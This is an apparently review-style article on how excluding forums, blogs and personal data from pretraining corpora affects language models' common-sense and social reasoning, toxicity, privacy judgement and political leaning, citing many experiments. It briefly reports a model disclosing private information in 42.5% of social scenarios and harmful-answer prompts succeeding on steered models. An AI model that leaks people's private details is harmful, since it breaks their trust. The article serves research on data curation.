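Adding medical sites raised the two scores by only 1.6 and 2.4 points, but these gains are the largest in each column. The other additions show how much scores move when the added text is mostly irrelevant. After only 100 billion tokens, adding medical sites had lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4 points and raised the other by 0.6, so a developer who ran only the short experiment would have concluded that medical sites made no difference.

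Fan and colleagues attribute the lack of a general loss to redundancy. Copies of *New York Times* articles remained on other sites, and Medical Xpress, a medical news site, reprints much of its text from elsewhere. So the share of documents with a long passage matching Medical Xpress fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%. For Stack Exchange, the share fell further, from 0.539% to 0.348%, and most of the remaining matches were references to other websites, not republished posts. Forum answers therefore seem less likely than news to survive elsewhere.

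In this experiment, the sites that lost the most documents were mainly about news, science and health, and the share of personal blogs in the corpus rose after filtering. The starting corpus, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only educational pages, so it probably had few chatty threads to remove. The results therefore don't show how losing personal writing affects a model.

Apertus gives a rough idea of how opt-outs work in a much larger training run. To choose their data, Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared web corpora without the compliance filter and later repeated most of the tests with it. These comparisons helped them pick a mixture but did not measure the filter's effect.

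*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives test scores for the smaller Apertus model, which has eight billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Apertus scored slightly lower than Llama on HellaSwag (81.0 and 81.5), Social IQa (76.3 and 77.0), and CommonsenseQA (72.1 and 72.9). The gaps were wider on two medical exams, MedMCQA (51.7 and 56.5) and MedQA (47.6 and 53.7). This matches Fan and colleagues' finding about medical sites, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps to the opt-outs. For example, about 40% of Apertus's pretraining data is in languages other than English, which could easily lower its score on an English exam by a few points.

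### Training only on openly licensed text

A much stricter approach keeps only text that is in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text in *The Common Pile v0.1*, including research papers, old books, government documents, code, wikis and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. Most of the modern web is missing, including almost all social networks and personal sites. They were excluded because of copyright, not privacy.

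To compare corpora fairly, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of seven corpora. One was a filtered and reweighted version of their own corpus. Three others were also meant to contain only open text, and the remaining three were the Pile and the web corpora OSCAR and FineWeb. The model trained on their corpus beat those trained on the other open corpora on every test. It also scored highest of all seven on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

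Kandpal and colleagues' model did significantly worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA than the models trained on the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb. They also write that their model lost to the Pile's on only two tests, so the comparison with the Pile must be wrong for one of these three. All three tests draw on everyday knowledge, and few research papers or court rulings explain household tasks such as removing candle wax from a tablecloth.

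Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the corpus lacks relevant text. They cite earlier work in which HellaSwag scores depended most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. One of their side experiments fits this explanation. When they trained a model without the corpus's small amount of text written as tasks for language models, only the HellaSwag score fell noticeably. If a corpus has little everyday material, removing a bit more of it should lower scores on a test like this.

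The explanation also fits Fan and colleagues' results. Personal blogs made up a larger share of their corpus after filtering, and both of their main models scored 42.0% on HellaSwag. But nobody has confirmed the explanation by adding blogs and tutorials to the Common Pile and checking whether the scores recover. The Common Pile also lacks most recent books and news, and either gap could affect the scores.

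The same weakness appeared in larger models. Kandpal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It did well on MMLU and programming tests but trailed models with similar training budgets on HellaSwag and PIQA. A version trained on two trillion tokens did especially well on Social IQa, even though its corpus contained little social media.

Olmo 3 shows a similar split. Its mixture of web topics strongly favours science and software pages. The seven-billion-parameter version scored lower than its predecessor, OLMo 2, on HellaSwag (77.7 against 82.2), but higher on Social IQa (80.3 against 77.5) and on the science and technology questions in MMLU (59.7 against 53.2). Many other things changed between the two models, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of the mixture. Still, the mixed results are a reason not to treat "common sense" as one ability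 that rises or falls with the amount of informal text.

The practical risk of a privacy filter is that it may remove pages that teach something ordinary because they also identify their author. A hobby blog, for example, usually has a name on it, and often an email address and some family news. Masking the email address would keep the blog's instructions for, say, pruning a pear tree. A filter that drops every page with a name or contact details would remove those instructions, and would make the corpus's mix of documents more like the Common Pile's.

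### Technical forums and social forums

Forums differ in what a model can learn from them and in how much they reveal about people. On technical forums, users ask why a program crashes or how to prove a theorem. Social forums also contain users' accounts of their marriages, illnesses and arguments, so the privacy case for excluding them is much stronger.

The Common Pile kept Stack Exchange, discussions attached to code on GitHub, and the Ubuntu chat logs, but its models were still weak on HellaSwag and PIQA. Although these technical sources contain plenty of informal English, they evidently can't replace all the everyday writing that a corpus loses when it leaves out most of the web.

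There is less evidence about what a model would lose without technical forums. When Longpre and colleagues removed the group of data that included Stack Exchange, the average score fell by only 0.1 points. But that group was mostly code, and none of their question sets tests programming or troubleshooting, where Stack Exchange ought to help most. Zhao and colleagues' unlearning experiment covered Stack Exchange separately, but their method probably damaged the model in general. A fair test would be to remove only Stack Exchange and then ask the model about specific error messages and less popular software.

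Magnusson and colleagues have already released models trained on Dolma with and without Reddit, along with test results, but their paper doesn't give scores for each corpus. They also trained models on Dolma without code, and without code and maths. A developer could therefore repeat the check that undermines the common-sense result from the Pile, by testing whether removing Reddit lowers the score on a given test more than removing code does.

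With only three full runs per corpus, small differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The probability a model assigns to the right answer may be a more sensitive measure for Social IQa. Among Magnusson and colleagues' 150-million-parameter models, that probability varied widely between corpora.

The Allen Institute for AI has changed how it uses Reddit. Its first models, described in *OLMo* (2024), were trained on Dolma, which includes Reddit data. The main training mixture for Olmo 3 has no separate Reddit or Stack Exchange component. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 76% of its 5.9 trillion tokens, and most of the rest is scientific documents, code and mathematics. Forum pages can still get in through the web crawl because the developers sorted web pages by topic, not by format.

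Reddit data is included again in a short second stage of 100 billion tokens, 5.9% of which comes from Reddit To Flashcards, a collection of questions and answers that a language model generated from posts. This approach could help protect privacy, since a flashcard can keep a fact from a thread without the username or the life story around it. Converting posts to flashcards would also discard most of the disagreement, hesitation and small talk. A developer would need to check the flashcards for personal details, because a question generated from a post about someone's illness could repeat them.

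*Olmo 3* also describes the microanneal, a small late-training test for such a source. The developers finish training one copy of a model on five billion tokens from the source and five billion of ordinary web text, and another copy on ten billion tokens of web text alone. A developer could train a third copy on the original posts to find out what is lost when a forum is rewritten as flashcards.

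Forums can also influence a corpus that contains none of their posts. One of the Pile's larger components consists of pages linked in popular Reddit posts, and removing it lowered performance by 1.4 points on average. Olmo 3's quality filter was trained on examples of good text that came partly from ELI5, a collection of explanations from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers. A developer who excludes Reddit posts for privacy can still use both the linked pages and the filter, because the list of links reveals little about who posted them and the filter only scores other text.

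### When other text fills the gap

A filter is less likely to remove a fact entirely if the fact appears on several pages. Suppose a filter removes 8% of pages at random. A fact that appears on only one page has an 8% chance of disappearing from the corpus. If it appears on two pages, the chance of losing both is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, and with three pages the chance of losing all of them is about 0.05%. Almost everything tested on MMLU appears on far more than three pages, so a filter like this should hardly affect the score.

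Source exclusion, however, removes whole kinds of sites rather than pages at random. If three threads on three forums explain how to fix the same fault in an old boiler, and no other site mentions it, excluding all forums removes every copy. Whether information stays in the data therefore depends more on whether it also appears on a kind of site the filter keeps than on how many copies exist.

Longpre and colleagues found that removing academic papers did not lower scores on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9 points. They suggest that ordinary web pages and books cover enough academic material to make up for the missing papers. Removing PubMed, however, sharply lowered scores on biomedical questions, presumably because few other sources go into the same detail. News, like most academic material, is also available elsewhere, since other sites reprint and discuss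 it and encyclopedias include the important parts.

Forums probably contain both widely repeated knowledge and knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. A thread about the rules of chess or the causes of the First World War repeats what thousands of other pages say. A thread in which people compare the side effects of a rare drug, or work out why two particular devices won't connect, may be the only source of that information. Standard tests mostly measure widely repeated knowledge, so a developer could exclude every forum and see no change in the scores, even if the model could no longer answer obscure questions that matter most to some users.

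A model also can't learn a kind of writing from copies of its facts on other pages. If a filter removes all tutorials, the model may still learn elsewhere that baking soda reacts with vinegar, but it will see few examples of people doing a household task step by step. The Common Pile's results suggest that this affects scores on some tests even when a corpus is strong on facts.

Deduplicating a corpus before excluding sources can accidentally remove articles that also appeared on sites the developer meant to keep. Olmo 3's developers first removed exact duplicates, many of them repeated crawls of the same page, which cut their web corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. They then looked for near-copies, including pages copied from one site to another, and kept only the most recent in each set. If the copy kept is on a site that is later excluded, the corpus loses the article.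 Excluding the sources first leaves a copy from another site.

The same redundancy makes excluding sites less effective at protecting personal data. If another site has copied a forum post about someone's divorce, excluding the forum leaves the copy in the corpus, so exclusion protects less privacy than the list of excluded sites suggests. Exclusion protects people best when their posts appear nowhere else, which is also when the model loses the most information. Masking personal details avoids some of this conflict because a developer can apply it to every copy and keep the rest of the text.

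Before training anything, a developer can estimate how much of a forum's content also appears elsewhere in the corpus. The developer would take a random sample of a few hundred threads, write down the main fact or piece of advice in each, and search the rest of the corpus for it. The search has to allow for different wording, because matching long passages finds only reprints. If nearly all of the content turns up on other kinds of site, a model trained without the forum should lose little general knowledge. The developer can use any content that doesn't turn up to write test questions for an ablation.

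## Removing conversation and opinion: social reasoning

In forum threads, reviews and personal blogs, people often explain why someone did something and how others felt about it. A model trained without this text might therefore be worse at social reasoning, which means inferring what people think, feel, intend or will do. Published experiments don't show a clear loss, but they could easily have missed one. None of them tests a privacy filter. The closest add or leave out the same kinds of text for other reasons, and they measure social reasoning with a test on which small models barely improve during training.

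### Two kinds of test

For *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers turned short events into social situations and wrote questions about them. In one item, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared over the floor, and the model has to choose what she will want to do next: taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. Some wrong answers are right answers to a different question about the same situation, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand, so picking an answer on the right topic isn't enough. People get 84% to 87% of the questions right.

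A model can get part of its score without reading the situation. Sap and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model on the training questions, and it scored 66.0%. A version that saw only the three answers still scored 45.5%. Most of the small models in filter experiments score between 40% and 51%. They weren't fine-tuned on the training questions, so the comparison is loose, but scores in that range don't demonstrate much understanding of people.

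False-belief tests are narrower. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses 12 stories in 16 versions each. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is gone. David comes back, and the text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". A model that tracks what David knows should give "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In other versions David watches Marta move the wine, so "fridge" is correct. A model has to get both kinds right, because one that always chose the first location would pass every false-belief item. Guessing gives a score of 50% on the full set.

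### Training on one register at a time

A register is a kind of text defined by its situation of use. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort an English web corpus by register. They then trained 12 models on one category each, five on mixtures and one on a random sample of the whole corpus. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, repeating some text where a register was too small. They tested the models on nine benchmarks, including Social IQa, HellaSwag and MMLU.

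The random sample averaged 45.7% across the nine tests. Only pages that combine instructions with information scored higher, at 46.5%. Opinion, which covers reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, scored 44.7%, narrative 44.1%, discussion forums 43.1% and news 41.8%. Song lyrics scored lowest, at 35.8%.

Narrative and opinion were among the best registers on Social IQa, but no model gained more than about three percentage points on this test during training. One of the two models that gained this much was trained on the pages of instructions and information, which doesn't fit well with the idea that stories have a special role. The ranking of registers on this test is weak evidence, because Myntti and colleagues trained each model once, and gaps of less than about three points on Social IQa can easily be due to chance.

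Most of the narrative register is news, yet the model trained only on news did worse than the narrative model on every test except MMLU and one set of science questions. If narrative text does help with social reasoning, the help probably comes from its blogs. People write about their families and friends in these blogs, so a privacy filter that drops whole documents would remove many of them.

### Does forum text do harm or take up space?

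Myntti and colleagues built their mixtures by adding one register at a time, always in equal shares:

| Training text | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions and pages that combine instructions with information | 46.6% |
| The same plus opinion | 47.5% |
| The same plus opinion and narrative | 47.2% |
| The same plus opinion, narrative and forums | 46.4% |
| The same plus opinion, narrative, forums and speech | 46.5% |

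Adding forums to the training mix cut the share of each other component from a fifth to a sixth and lowered the average score by 0.9 points. Myntti and colleagues suggest that forum text may harm the abilities these tests measure, or that it may contribute less than the text it displaces.

Displacement seems more likely. The model trained only on forums improved from 33.7% to 43.1% between its first and last checkpoints, so forum text evidently teaches much of what the tests require. The other ingredients teach more of it. If a mixture scored the average of what its ingredients score alone, adding forums would lower the result by 0.3 points and adding opinion would lower it by 0.2. Adding forums actually lowered it by more than that, and adding opinion raised it by 0.9, so the ingredients evidently interact in ways that can't be predicted from their separate scores.

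The drop could also be partly due to chance. If each test score varied by one point between training runs, a gap of 0.9 points between two nine-test averages would fall just short of statistical significance. A developer could separate the two explanations by training one model on the mixture without forums and another on the same text plus extra forum text. If the second model does no worse, forum text isn't harmful in itself.

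We can infer little about social reasoning from either explanation, since only one of the nine tests measures it directly. The experiment also differs from privacy filtering because Myntti and colleagues added forums to a selection of the most useful registers, while a filter removes them from a web crawl that also contains advertisements and machine-translated pages. If those pages replace the forums, the average score could fall.

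### Forum pages in mixtures and quality filters

Question-and-answer forums such as Quora and Stack Exchange supply 0.8% of the text in the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted by format, and comment sections and discussion forums supply 8.3%. A filter that excluded all these pages would therefore remove about 9% of a typical cleaned web crawl.

The mixture tuned for MMLU contained three times as much text from question-and-answer forums as the original corpus (2.4%), but hardly more from comment sections and discussion forums (8.7%). In the matching mixture of topics, the share of pages about social life fell from 4.8% to 0.1%. This makes sense for an exam, because a page that answers a chemistry question is more like MMLU than a page about a family quarrel is. Choosing data by MMLU scores could therefore keep technical forums and remove most writing about relationships.

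Quality filters also change the mixture. FineWeb-Edu's filter for educational pages cut the share of comment sections and discussion forums to 4.4%. The MMLU score rose from 30.3% to 34.3%, while the Social IQa score fell from 49.9% to 47.9%. The MMLU gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since the test has about 14,000 questions, but the Social IQa drop could easily be.

At first sight, Social IQa scores seem to follow the share of forum text across Wettig and colleagues' other models. The last column shows the results when the researchers combined a format mixture with a topic mixture, which should leave the forum share nearly unchanged.

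| How the pages were chosen | Comment sections and discussion forums | Social IQa | Social IQa with topics also rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for text like chatbot conversations | 12.4% | 50.7% | – |
| Formats tuned for MMLU | 8.7% | 50.6% | 48.3% |
| Original corpus | 8.3% | 49.9% | – |
| Formats tuned for MMLU and HellaSwag | 6.2% | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Formats tuned for HellaSwag | 4.8% | 48.7% | 50.3% |
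| FineWeb-Edu filter | 4.4% | 47.9% | – |

In the third column, the three models with the most forum text have the three highest scores, but in the last column the order is reversed, and the model with the least forum text did best. The amount of text about social life doesn't explain the scores either. The topic mixture with almost none scored 48.8%, and the one with the most (6.1%) scored 47.6%.

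All 17 models in these experiments scored between 47.4% and 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Different random seeds alone could produce that much variation, so the two-point fall with FineWeb-Edu doesn't show whether removing conversation harms social reasoning.

### When false-belief reasoning appears

False-belief tests are unsuitable for small models, which can't do them. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested checkpoints from the pretraining of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models. The seven-billion-parameter model scored over 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training, but it needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief set.

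Rivière and colleagues found that performance depends on model size and the amount of training text together. Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, performed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also failed, despite its much larger training set.

Myntti and colleagues, like Wettig and colleagues, trained models about the size of that smallest model, on no more than 100 billion tokens. These models would probably score at chance on a false-belief test whether or not their training data included forums, so the test couldn't detect any damage from a filter. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 50 times the computing of one of Wettig and colleagues' runs, or roughly 9,000 hours on an H100 chip, and a fair comparison needs several such models.

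Even large models perform unevenly on these tests. The table gives the accuracy of OLMo 2 models on Kouwenhoven and colleagues' tests after full pretraining but before any post-training. Each item ends with either what the character thinks ("Ed thinks the keys are in the") or what the character does ("Ed goes to get the keys from the").

| Did the character see the move? | Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
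|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | goes | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| No | thinks | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Yes | goes | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Yes | thinks | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The 13-billion-parameter model does very well in the second row, but when the text says a character "thinks" something, it also tends to predict a mistaken belief even if the character watched the object move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that writers mostly use "thinks" when a belief differs from the facts, since they would otherwise write "knows", and that models learn this association. In Rivière and colleagues' tests, the same model predicted that Marta would look in the wrong place even after she had moved the wine herself.

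People show a milder form of this bias. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models with human readers and found that both were more likely to attribute a false belief after "thinks". Patterns in language could account for the size of that effect in people, but not for how strongly people respond to what a character has seen. Only 14 of the models responded to this reliably, and the best model got 74.5% of items right, compared with 82.7% for people.

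A filter could therefore change a false-belief score without changing how well a model understands beliefs. Forum users often write "I think" to soften a claim they believe is true. Without those posts, a model might associate "think" more strongly with error, which would raise its score when the character missed the move and lower its score when the character saw the move. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to report all four conditions separately.

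Rivière and colleagues found that post-training clearly improved the 13-billion-parameter model on items where a character did not see the move and the text doesn't say "thinks". In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' tests, post-training made the 32-billion-parameter model worse on items where the character had seen the move.

### Do models need conversation to learn this?

No published experiment seems to have traced false-belief reasoning to dialogue, fiction or forums by training large enough models with and without them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues list web crawls, Wikipedia, code, academic papers and mathematics among the sources of the open models' training data. Most of the forum threads and stories in OLMo 2's data presumably came from the web crawl, where they are hard to separate. The data may also have included descriptions of the classic false-belief test from pages about psychology.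 Kouwenhoven and colleagues write that finding out how much the models rely on such descriptions would require pretraining on data without them. If the models rely on them heavily, a filter could exclude every forum without lowering the test score.

Experiments with small models show that training only on dialogue isn't enough for social reasoning. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) reports on two models trained only on speech addressed to children. More of this speech improved several kinds of causal and physical reasoning, but attributing beliefs remained difficult. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title from a small model trained only on conversations between children and their caregivers. But even the larger collection in *BabyReasoningBench* was thousands of times smaller than the 300 billion tokens that OLMo 2 needed, so these models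 would probably have failed whatever kind of text they were trained on.

For learning social reasoning, whether a text requires the reader to infer mental states may matter more than whether it is a conversation. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) reports that fine-tuning improved models' reasoning about mental states only when the examples required such reasoning. Examples that only required tracking where things were didn't help. The experiment used fine-tuning on artificial stories, so it is only indirect evidence about pretraining, but it suggests that a story requiring inferences about mental states could teach more social reasoning than a technical support thread.

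There are other reasons to expect stories and opinion pieces to teach social inference about as well as conversation does. A narrator often states what people in a conversation leave unsaid, for example that a woman stopped calling because she felt ashamed. A reviewer or columnist explains why other people behaved badly. The Common Pile model's good score on Social IQa also supports this expectation, since its corpus contains no social media.

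However, any advantage that models trained on narrative have on these tests may partly reflect familiarity with the format. Social IQa and false-belief items are short third-person stories, whereas forum text consists mostly of people addressing each other as "you".

The categories also overlap. Tomasz's post about his sister is a story, and it includes an inference about a mother's silence ("I think she's scared"). The forum adds replies, in which strangers might suggest that the mother is proud, or hurt, or waiting for Dana to call first. A novel contains dialogue too, but its author usually settles what the characters meant. Excluding forums would therefore leave plenty of social inference in the corpus but remove many examples of people disagreeing about someone's motives. On present evidence, stories and opinion could plausibly supply the inferences that Social IQa covers, but there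 is almost no evidence about whether they can replace forum replies.

### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Tomasz ends his post by asking whether anyone else has "been stuck in the middle like this". The literal question needs only a yes or no, but he wants sympathy and probably advice, and a model has to infer this to reply well. A multiple-choice test can include such indirect requests, but it lists the right interpretation among the options, so the model doesn't have to come up with it.

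*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 open models on 22 sets of questions about mental states and 16 about pragmatics, the study of what people mean beyond their literal words. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.68). A model's score on mental states also predicted its score on pragmatics better than its general language ability did. A filter that damages one ability might therefore damage both. But every question was multiple choice, so the study didn't measure how well the models hold a conversation.

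Repairing a misunderstanding takes several turns. Suppose someone tells Tomasz to apologise to his mother, and he answers that she is angry with Dana, not with him. The next reply has to drop that advice and start again from his correction. Such exchanges are common in forum threads but rare in reviews and encyclopedia articles. The tests also don't measure tone. "Your mother will get over it" and "Give her time, she may come round" make much the same prediction, but Tomasz would probably welcome only the second.

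A developer can test base models on some of this with conversations whose speakers agreed to their use. Each conversation is cut off just after someone corrects a misunderstanding, and the model has to pick out the real next turn from a pair that also includes another turn by the same speaker from elsewhere in the conversation. If the speakers differed, a model trained on forums could do better just by recognising an informal style. To test tone and indirect requests, the developer would have to give the filtered and unfiltered models identical post-training, then have people compare their replies without knowing which model wrote them.

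## Bias, toxicity and character

A model's character is the tone, dispositions and values it shows consistently across conversations. It includes how warmly the model replies to someone in distress, whether it tends to keep a confidence, and which side it takes in a moral dispute. Pretraining could shape character through examples of how people talk and behave, and post-training could do so by rewarding some kinds of reply and discouraging others.

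No published experiment seems to compare the characters of assistants trained with and without a privacy filter. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from experiments that removed or added toxic text, political posts or writing about AI.

### Removing toxic text

Longpre and colleagues tested toxicity filters on a version of C4 built without the word blocklist. They scored each page with Perspective API, a classifier trained on people's ratings of insults, threats and obscenity in online comments. They removed pages that scored above a threshold and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. The table shows how its average score on question-answering tests differed from that of a model trained on every page.

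| Pages removed | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (the least toxic pages) | 92% | +1.7 |

Heavier filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. Fine-tuning every model on the training examples of each recognition test did not make up for what the models had missed in pretraining. Removing the least toxic pages from the pretraining data produced the best model on every recognition test.

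The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, so part of the 2.7-point loss may come from training on less text. But which text is removed also matters, since a quality filter that removed 54% of C4 raised the average by 0.7 points. Quality filtering made the models' output more toxic, and so did removing the highest-quality pages instead. The toxicity of a model's output therefore depends on more than the amount of toxic text in the corpus.

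Longpre and colleagues also measured toxicity in the models they trained on the Pile with one group of sources removed. Removing the "social" group, which has no advice forums or social networks, made almost no difference. Removing books reduced toxic output by 6.2% and the models' ability to recognize toxicity by 1.3%. Because books contain so many identifiers, a privacy filter that drops documents with names might have the same effect. The evidence is thin, because about two thirds of the 6.2% reduction comes from one measure whose margin of error is as large as the change.

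### Adding toxic forum text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on toxic text makes it easier to correct afterwards. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, to a fixed amount of C4. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with about a billion parameters each on every mixture.

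Their hypothesis concerns how a model stores concepts. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

Here, v_i and v_j are unit vectors in the directions of the two concepts. If the entanglement is zero, a developer can suppress the concept without affecting any other, but if it is close to one, suppressing the concept also suppresses another. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were highly entangled and became less so as the researchers added examples of them. A corpus with little toxic text might likewise leave toxicity entangled with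 harmless concepts.

To test this in the larger models, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head, a component that relates a token to earlier ones. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text in its training data than in the model with none. More importantly, more heads in the 4chan model had highly accurate probes, and these are the heads a developer would adjust to change the model's behaviour.

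The next table shows how toxic the models' output was, on a scale from 0 to 100, after several kinds of correction. Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that tend to lead models to produce toxic text. Steering shifts the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

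| Correction | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

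The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the one trained without it, but was less toxic after every correction. The gain was small with supervised fine-tuning and large with preference training. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the pretraining data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the model trained without any. With preference training, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

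Stronger steering reduced toxicity further but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When strongly steered models were tested with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers, the prompts succeeded 46% of the time on models trained without 4chan text and 38.5% of the time on models trained with it. This difference could be due to chance.

All the added text came from 4chan, so the experiment can't separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of training on more forum conversation. It does show that a base model's behaviour can be a poor predictor of the finished assistant's. A developer who compared only the base models would have preferred the corpus that produced the worse model after correction.

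### Recognising and protecting personal data

A privacy filter might have a similar effect on personal data. A model that has seen few addresses, diagnoses and family secrets could be worse at recognising them, and therefore harder to train to protect them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives some support for this, finding that models tended to represent the relation between a pair such as France and Paris more cleanly when the two appeared together more often in pretraining text. But that paper is about facts, and judging whether a detail is private is a different skill.

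The loss should also depend on the kind of filter. Tomasz gives his email address in the invented forum post because he would "rather not do it all in public". Span masking removes the address but keeps his reason, so a model can still learn that people prefer to discuss family matters privately. Dropping the whole post removes both. Some safety researchers avoid the same problem by rewriting pages on dangerous topics instead of dropping them. The method in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) adds context that explains why something is unsafe, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) says the aim is for the model to still know about the topic.

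Existing tests of privacy judgement compare finished models, not pretraining corpora. They suggest that a model can recognise private information and still disclose it. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) uses the theory of contextual integrity, in which the acceptability of sharing information depends on what it is, who receives it and on what terms. For example, Dana's quarrel with her mother may be a fair topic between siblings but not between Tomasz and Dana's next employer.

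The researchers probed four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes separated acceptable from unacceptable sharing almost perfectly in scenarios built from templates, but their AUROC was at most 0.84 on an independent test, so the templates' regular wording probably helped. The researchers then had one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, play a character in 200 social scenarios, and it disclosed private information in 42.5% of them. Sharing was appropriate in half of the scenarios. If all the leaks came from the other half, the model leaked private information in 85 of those 100 scenarios.

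Steering the model along three directions at once (the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing) cut leaks from 42.5% to 5%. This works only because the model already represents those distinctions. A filter that blurred them might make both steering and post-training less effective, as leaving 4chan posts out of the training data did for toxicity, though nobody seems to have tested this for privacy.

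People also disagree about what is private. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) reports that language models' privacy ratings of texts matched the average human rating better than people's ratings matched one another, but matched individual people's ratings less well. A filtered model could therefore still match the average rating well while misjudging what a particular person would want to keep private.

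Filtering can also change which personal data a model reveals. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that removing some personal information from training text can cause a model to memorise other personal information. Adding personal information also increased memorisation of other items, by up to 7.5 times. A filter that misses many identifiers may therefore shift some of the risk to the people whose identifiers it missed.

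A developer can test recognition and discretion separately in matched models with identical post-training. The models would mark the private details in a set of messages to test recognition, then act for someone who has told them a secret to test discretion. Some scenarios should require sharing private information, such as telling a doctor about an allergy, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfectly discreet.

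### Political leaning after training on Reddit or news

The best-known experiment on political sources is by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining separate copies of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size, each containing left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either Reddit or news sites. The "centrist" Reddit text came from forums that are not about politics. They first removed posts and articles that a classifier flagged as hate speech, to avoid creating hateful models.

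Feng and colleagues measured political leaning with the political compass test, which turns reactions to 62 statements into a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. The models generally shifted toward the leaning of the text they were trained on. Most shifts were small, but left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, from mildly conservative to mildly liberal. On average, Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score more than news did (1.60 points against 0.64), while news changed its economic score more (0.90 against 0.61). Feng and colleagues suggest this is because people on social media argue more about cultural issues, while newspapers report more on the economy.

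If the same holds in full pretraining, excluding forums while keeping news would weaken one influence on a model's social views and increase journalism's influence on its economic views. Neither effect would make the model neutral, and the direction of the overall shift in its views would depend on which forums the corpus had contained.

The researchers then fine-tuned the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech. The table gives their scores by the group that the hate speech targets.

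| Extra pretraining text | Black people | Muslims | Women | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.7 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

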